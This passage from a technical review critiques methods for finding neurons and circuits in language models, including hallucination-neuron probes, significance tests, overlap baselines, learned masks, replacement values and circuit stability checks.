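**Resampling.** The researchers drew five new training sets from the original examples, with some examples appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeated the selection on each. The table shows the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets have ten neurons each and share six, the overlap is 6/14 = 0.43. A value of 0.47 means about four of the ten neurons change from one sample to the next. This is far more agreement than expected by chance, but too little to attach much meaning to any single neuron on the list.

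An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values. Suppose two neurons have identical activity and the probe needs a total weight of 2.

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or similar neurons share it, so which neuron gets the weight depends on small accidents in the data. The L2 penalty is lower when the neurons share the weight. Between 0 and 25 percent of the neurons selected with L1 appeared in an equally long list from the L2 probe. The overlap should have been higher if the selected neurons were the only good predictors, because both probes should then rank them near the top.

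The strongest evidence against a unique set of neurons comes from using one dataset's probe on another dataset. No neuron was selected for both NQ-Open and BioASQ, yet the NQ-Open probe separated true from false BioASQ answers with a score of 0.81. Many different neurons evidently carry enough information to detect false answers.

### A significance test with the wrong comparison

The audit also tested the H-neurons' effect on accuracy, using 500 questions and five random seeds for each model.

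| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-neurons switched off | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| H-neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Switching off the H-neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 0.024, or 12 questions in 500. Switching off the random neurons instead lowered it by 0.014, or 7 questions, which is more than half as much. In MedGemma, switching off the random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as switching off the H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

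Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random neurons. Their p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, do not support this, because the test compared switching off the H-neurons with no intervention at all. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose outcome differs between two conditions. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is

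(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose that switching off the H-neurons spoils 20 answers and repairs 8, for a net loss of 12. The statistic is 144/28 = 5.1, which is significant. Now compare the H-neurons with the random ones, and suppose that 15 questions come out worse and 10 better, for a net difference of 5. The statistic is 25/25 = 1, which is not. The individual counts are invented, but the net differences match the Gemma results. The necessary test would compare the H-neurons with many random sets on the same questions.

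The direction of the effect is also ambiguous. If H-neurons cause a model to make things up, switching them off might reduce false answers. But the audit counts refusals as wrong, so accuracy could fall because the model admits ignorance more often. It could also fall because the model has become slightly worse at everything, which Cavus and colleagues say they cannot rule out without testing other abilities. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations.

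### Do the same neurons work in other domains?

Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether H-neurons found in one field work in another. They trained probes in five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. Within a field, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one with a probability of 0.78. When they tested a probe on another field, that probability fell to 0.56, little better than guessing. Retraining the probes with different random seeds gave an average overlap of 0.47, about the same as the audit found for TriviaQA.

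Probes did transfer in the other two studies, but those studies tested transfer between sets of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi tested it between very different tasks. In their finance task, the model judges the sentiment of a sentence, and a wrong judgement counts as a hallucination, though it is an ordinary classification error rather than an invented fact. Most likely, the H-neurons found on trivia transfer to similar questions but don't signal errors in general.

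Uniqueness may also depend on how confident the model is. In Yavuz's two-step questions, 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin had two separate groups of neurons that could each reverse the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a large margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, the same set of neurons could look replaceable on hard questions and unique on easy ones.

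### How much overlap to expect between tasks

If a researcher finds neurons for two tasks, the overlap between the lists might show whether the tasks share machinery. But any two lists overlap to some extent by chance. For two random sets that each contain a fraction q of all neurons, the share in both is q² and the share in either is 2q − q². The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

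For sets of 1 percent, this is 0.5 percent. For sets of 40 percent, it is 0.4/1.6 = 25 percent.

*SelectInfer*, a paper on running language models on small devices, compares the most active 40 percent of neurons for answering questions, translating and summarising. It treats the 24 to 26 percent overlap between these tasks as evidence that each task has its own specialised neurons. The paper never defines how it measures overlap, and the result means something different under each plausible definition.

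| Measure | Two random 40 percent sets | What 24 to 26 percent would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons ÷ neurons in either set | 25% | what chance would give |
| Shared neurons ÷ neurons in one set | 40% | much less sharing than chance |
| Shared neurons ÷ all neurons | 16% | more sharing than chance |

This is harder to settle because another part of the paper reports an overlap of 68 to 72 percent between tasks for what appears to be the same comparison of the top 40 percent of neurons. The paper uses this overlap as evidence for general neurons. If the figure is a share of one task's set, the tasks share about 27 to 29 percent of all neurons (0.4 × 0.68 and 0.4 × 0.72). That is close to the other result, 24 to 26 percent, so the two could be nearly the same overlap divided by different totals. But the overlap within a task, 59 to 70 percent, can't be a share of all neurons, because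 two 40 percent sets can share at most 40 percent.

General neurons tend to be active on every task, so it would be surprising if rankings by activity overlapped only at chance level. The low overlap figure is not good evidence for specialised neurons until it is clear what the paper measured.

*SelectInfer* does show that the ranking is useful. On Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers loaded 70 percent of the neurons in most layers and used an existing method to choose which of those to compute. When the loaded neurons were chosen by activity, the model answered 11.6 percent of the questions in one reading test exactly, compared with 0.3 percent when they were chosen at random. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, at 35.7 against 29.7 percent. But the loaded neurons included both task-specific and general ones, so this comparison doesn't test specialisation. Testing that would require loading, for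 example, the translation neurons for a question-answering task.

Chance overlap is less of a problem when the sets are small. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for units that distinguish human writing from the output of particular language models. It chose them from 9,216 units, which are probably the entries of BERT's layer vectors rather than neurons in the sense used here. The sets for different language models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.073, about 24 times the roughly 0.003 expected for random sets of the same size.

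Comparing the overlap between two tasks' neurons with the overlap between random sets from the whole model can still exaggerate how much the tasks share. Two random lists of 100 neurons from RoBERTa-base share 0.27 neurons on average, but two lists drawn from the same layer of 3,072 neurons share 3.3 on average. Two tasks could therefore seem to share neurons only because scores tend to be higher in the upper layers for both. The random sets should match each list's distribution over the layers, as they do in ablation.

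### Whether the neurons help with a real task

If neurons support an ability, changing them might improve it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this with language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on a task in English and tested them in languages where the models do less well. During the test, they set the target language's neurons to their average activation in that language, a high value (the 90th percentile), a low value or zero.

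The table shows results for Llama with neurons chosen by LAPE. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In XQuAD, it answers questions from a passage, and the figures give the percentage of exact matches.

| Test | Unchanged | Average | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
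| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

Mondal and colleagues report an overall improvement of less than one percentage point. A few results on XQuAD were better. For example, with neurons chosen by a different score, using the average activation raised the result for Chinese from 56 to 61. But the losses were often far larger than the gains, and choosing the best of several settings for each language would again favor results that were high by chance.

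They also conclude that zeroing the neurons makes the models worse at predicting text without clearly harming their performance on tasks. This is true of XNLI and of most results with the other score, but not of the XQuAD results with LAPE. There, zeroing lowered every score in the table. In Mistral Nemo, for example, Vietnamese fell from 39 to 13 and Chinese from 47 to 14. The results for the two tasks may differ because XQuAD requires an answer in the target language, while XNLI requires only a choice among three labels.

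Kojima and colleagues successfully steered BLOOM's output language. That is compatible with these results, because neurons can control which language a model writes in without improving its reasoning in that language.

Training the language neurons did not help either. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, and Vietnamese accuracy on XNLI stayed at about 80 percent whether they trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese neurons or both. Training random neurons gave similar results. However, they also trained the attention layers each time. That may have been enough to learn the task, which could have hidden any difference between the neurons.

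## Checking neurons found by a learned mask

When a researcher ablates neurons chosen by a score, the result is new evidence, because the score doesn't depend on the effect of ablation. With a learned mask, training adjusts the switches until ablation has the intended effect, so a large effect on the training prompts shows only that the training worked. The mask may have found neurons that the model uses for the skill, or a set that happens to have the right effect on those prompts.

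### How much freedom a mask has

Choosing k neurons out of N takes about

k × [log₂(N/k) + 1.44] bits

Specifying which 1,000 of the 602,112 neurons in Gemma-2-9B were chosen takes 1,000 × (9.23 + 1.44), or about 10,700 bits. A researcher who ranks neurons by a fixed score can tune only the cut-off to the ablation results, and specifying that cut-off takes at most 19 bits.

The training prompts restrict this choice much less than one might expect. For the capital of France as an open question, Elhelo and colleagues trained on roughly 145 prompts, not counting reordered answer options: five wordings of the target question, five wordings for each of about 23 other countries, and five wordings in each of five other formats. Suppose the neurons must meet two yes-or-no conditions for each prompt, one for ablation and one for patching, and a random set meets each condition half the time. About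 2^10,400 sets of 1,000 neurons would meet all 290 conditions by chance.

This calculation overstates the risk, because neurons don't behave like independent coin flips and a mask can only use effects that the model's weights allow. It still shows why a mask's success in training is weak evidence, though it doesn't show that any particular mask is an accident.

### Masks that make random networks work

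Research on image classifiers shows that a mask can create a skill in an untrained network just by selecting which weights to keep. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues found masks that made networks with random weights recognise handwritten digits far better than chance. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a large random network that classified photographs about as well as a smaller network trained in the usual way.

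Those masks switched individual weights on or off, which gives them far more freedom than a mask over neurons. The results still suggest that training the same mask, with the same settings, on a model with randomised weights would be a useful control. Cao and colleagues ran a control of this kind on BERT with random weights, and the masked model did far worse.

A second control keeps the trained model but shuffles the labels, as in the control for activation scores. If a keep-mask trained on the shuffled labels still reaches a low training loss, the mask has enough freedom to memorise the examples.

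A remove-mask needs a different control, because a random model has no skill to remove. The researcher can instead split ten wordings of the question about France's capital at random into two groups, and train a mask to break the answer for one group and spare it for the other. If this mask separates its groups as cleanly as the original mask separates open questions from multiple choice, then clean separation on training prompts is weak evidence about formats. With 19 such random splits, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, and training the masks would take about 17 hours at the 54 minutes per mask estimated earlier.

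### What held-out wordings and facts exclude

Elhelo and colleagues consider the objection that their search is flexible enough to find suitable sets in any large network. They reply that they measured every result on wordings and facts they had kept out of training.

This answers the worry about memorised wordings well, since a mask that had only learned to break five particular sentences would probably fail on new ones. But each mask has a single target fact, which is always included in training, so the held-out facts test only whether the mask leaves them intact. All the formats in the test also appear in the loss. Elhelo and colleagues report no control with a random model or an arbitrary target.

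A rival explanation is that the model stores each fact once and reads it out with different neurons for each format. If so, removing the readout neurons for open questions should damage open questions about every country, and removing a stored fact should damage that fact in every format. The experiments found neither effect.

The mask might also combine neurons that are each fairly general. Suppose an answer needs 7 points to be correct. Neurons for France supply 5 points and neurons for open questions supply another 5, and other countries and formats work the same way. The mask selects France neurons worth 2 points and open-question neurons worth 2.

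| Prompt | Intact | Mask's neurons ablated | Country name replaced | Mask's neurons patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, open question | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| France, multiple choice | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Peru, open question | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Ablation breaks only the open question about France, although no neuron is specific to the combination of France and open questions. Testing new wordings and new countries would give the same result, but patching reveals the problem because it also restores the multiple-choice answer. In Elhelo and colleagues' experiments, patching generally recovered little in other formats, which counts against this explanation, at least in its simple form.

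Some of their evidence doesn't involve masks. They modelled the log-probability of the right answer in OLMo-3-7B as the sum of an effect of the fact, an effect of the format and an interaction between the two. If the format made no difference to which facts the model can retrieve, the interaction should be zero. In the final model, the interaction explained 23 percent of the variation. Some interaction could arise because probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the separation between formats as a product of the mask search.

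### Reading the overlap between masks

When Elhelo and colleagues retrained their masks without the rule against sharing neurons, the sets for different formats had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two formats would share about 95 neurons, compared with 8 for two random sets.

The sets are therefore mostly separate, but they share about twelve times as many neurons as they would by chance. The result shows that the rule against sharing did not cause the separation.

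The overlap of 0.05 between masks for different question formats doesn't show that the format caused the difference. Testing this requires measuring the overlap between two masks trained for the same fact in the same format from different random starts. If that overlap were also 0.05, the low overlap between formats would reflect the variability of the search. This baseline can vary greatly between setups. For example, Bayazit and colleagues' repeated neuron masks overlapped far more than their weight masks.

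### When the model can reason before answering

Elhelo and colleagues then tested the same masks while the model reasoned step by step. They let it write up to 200 tokens before answering. The table shows how much Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Neurons switched off | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the format in use | 20–72% | 12–30% |
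| Those found for another format, taking the most damaging | at most 8% | 11–31% |

The first row shows that the neurons are necessary for answering directly in one format, but the model can often still reach the same fact by writing out its reasoning. Any claim that neurons are necessary should therefore specify the format and whether the model could reason first. This matters most for someone trying to delete dangerous or private information, because a test with direct questions could suggest that the information is gone when the model can still produce it.

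In the second row, neurons that hardly mattered for a direct answer became important. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning uses the neurons for several formats. That would explain both rows, but a longer answer also gives any ablation more chances to cause an error. Choosing the most damaging of four sets for each fact also raises the figure. Ablating random sets of the same size, and again choosing the worst of four for each fact, would show how much of the damage doesn't depend on which neurons are ablated.

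Reasoning was also the only way of answering that the training loss had not covered, and the separation between formats was weaker when the model reasoned. A mask that is specific under the conditions its loss covers may therefore not be specific under others.

### The mask adapts to the replacement value

Training a mask finds which neurons can safely be switched off with a particular replacement value, so the result may not hold for another value. For example, the neurons with nearly constant activations across Yavuz's capital-city questions mattered under zero ablation but not under resampling. A remove-mask trained to preserve the answers to other capital-city questions would probably not select such neurons for removal, because they contribute to all the answers alike.

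In an appendix on validating circuits, Gao and colleagues compare their use of mean ablation with causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. First, replacing any node outside the circuit with its value from random text should not change the result. Second, if a researcher claims that two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not change the result either. Their circuits meet the second requirement on some tasks but not all.

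They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural internal state should harm the masked model much more often than help it, so the measured circuit would be too large rather than misleadingly small. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. However, gradient descent trains a mask specifically to lower the loss, so it could find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps. Their additional test, ablating the circuit in the otherwise intact model, is therefore essential.

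Patching from a matched prompt is even more lenient. Gao and colleagues found that it made good scores much easier to get but produced circuits that were less satisfactory as explanations.

The replacement value can also make the circuit a method finds several times larger. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested ACDC, a method that goes through connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. The task was to identify who receives an object in a sentence. The circuits found in GPT-2 averaged 353 connections and 91 percent accuracy when the replacement values came from altered prompts, compared with 2,195 connections and 88 percent accuracy when the values were zeros.

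A researcher should therefore train the mask with one replacement value and test it with the others. If a set of neurons passes only with the value used in training, the researcher should limit the claim to that kind of ablation.

### Neurons that oppose the skill

Some neurons make the right answer less likely, and a keep-mask can miss all of them. Suppose supporting neurons raise the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 5 and opposing neurons lower it by 2. The lead is then 3 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated.

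A mask can reproduce the lead of 3 by keeping only supporting neurons worth 3. Its faithfulness is then 3/3 = 1. If the researcher ablates only the kept neurons, the remaining supporters and opponents cancel out (2 − 2 = 0), so completeness is also perfect at 0. Yet the mask misses two-fifths of the support and all of the opposition.

Ablating the dropped neurons in small groups, with everything else intact, would reveal that the mask left out the opposing neurons, because removing them raises the lead from 3 to 5. Testing every group would take too long in a large model, but negative gradient scores can narrow down which neurons to test. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit contained such neurons.

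A loss based only on right answers makes this problem worse. Rescaling the output scores, as Gao and colleagues do, can also hide that the circuit's preference is much stronger or weaker than the full model's.

### Searching again for the same skill

Elhelo and colleagues suggest a further test, which they left for future work. A researcher could exclude the neurons already found for a fact and format, then search again. If a second set can also supply the answer, that would suggest that the information exists in more than one place. If removing the second set also stops the model from answering correctly, the two sets may be successive steps in one process. Without this test, researchers can't rule out that many other sets meet the criteria.

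*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports this kind of search for connections in GPT-2. After finding a first circuit R, the researchers added a penalty to the loss,

overlap penalty = (1/N) × Σ σ(θ_j), summed over every connection j in R

where N is the number of connections and σ(θ_j) is close to 1 when a switch is firmly on. The same term would work for neurons. On the task of identifying who receives an object, it led to two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both were 100 percent accurate, although they shared only 96 connections. That is an overlap of 4.1 percent, about twice what chance would give.

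The circuits found by twenty such searches had only 11 connections in common, out of about 930 in the average circuit. These 11 alone achieved over 90 percent accuracy, and three of them alone achieved 86.7 percent. Removing any one of the three from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Testing only single removals would therefore have made all three seem unimportant.

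*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the same conclusion. It compares 75 circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models, found with common or rare words. The circuits differed, but connections found with one group of words usually also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The same tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. Circuits can therefore overlap little and still share a small core that accounts for most of their performance. Researchers using neuron masks should likewise test the neurons that recur across runs as a separate set, rather than report only the overlap.

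The loss affects how much repeated searches agree. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which used another mask-training method, found that the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when training rewarded only right answers, and 0.34 when training compared the whole output distribution with the full model's. The second loss also requires the circuit to preserve predictions that are irrelevant to the task, so greater agreement doesn't prove that the search has isolated the skill more accurately.

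### Measuring stability

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose treating a circuit like any other estimate from a sample. They resampled the original examples 100 times, as in the H-neuron audit, and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

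They selected connections with gradient scores, so the figure may differ for neuron masks. At 54 minutes each, a hundred masks for a single fact and format would take 90 hours. Five masks are more realistic and give ten pairs to compare. But with only five training wordings, resampling them is a poor test of how the result would change with a better range of prompts.

The researcher's choices can matter more than the sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4 percent. This figure is low partly because the circuits had very different sizes. Even if a circuit of 1,000 connections contains every connection in a circuit of 10, their overlap is only 1 percent.

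A comparison at equal size avoids this problem. Mahale classified each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two circuits of the same size fell into different classes in 27 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The search clearly did better than chance, but a conclusion as basic as "this behaviour happens in the late layers" still depended on the settings.

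Even a perfect score doesn't establish that a circuit is the right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. More data or a better optimiser would not show which explanation is right. Testing a prediction about the intact model can help, because rival explanations may lead to different predictions. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors in the bracket counter.

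### Checks for scores and masks

The table lists what each kind of method establishes and which checks a researcher still has to add.

| Claim | From a score | From a mask | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not luck | Not established | Not established | For scores, shuffled labels and new examples. For masks, retraining with shuffled labels, an arbitrary target or a random model |
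| The neurons predict the skill | Yes, for activation scores | Not tested | New examples that rule out cues such as length or wording |
| The neurons affect the skill | No for activation scores, an estimate for gradient scores | Yes, on the training prompts | Ablation on new prompts, compared with many matched random sets |
| The neurons are sufficient | Not established | Yes for a keep-mask, with the replacement value used in training | Other replacement values, and patching into corrupted prompts |
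| The neurons are necessary | Not established | Yes for a remove-mask, in the formats used in training | Ablation in the intact model, other formats, and answers after reasoning |
| The neurons are specific | Only against the reference set, if the method filters | Only for the tasks that the loss spares | Related tasks outside the loss, and perplexity on ordinary text |
| The set is complete | Not established | Not established | Tests for opposing neurons, and removal of the combined sets from several searches |
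| The set is the only one | Not established | Not established | Repeated searches with an overlap penalty, which can disprove uniqueness but not prove it |
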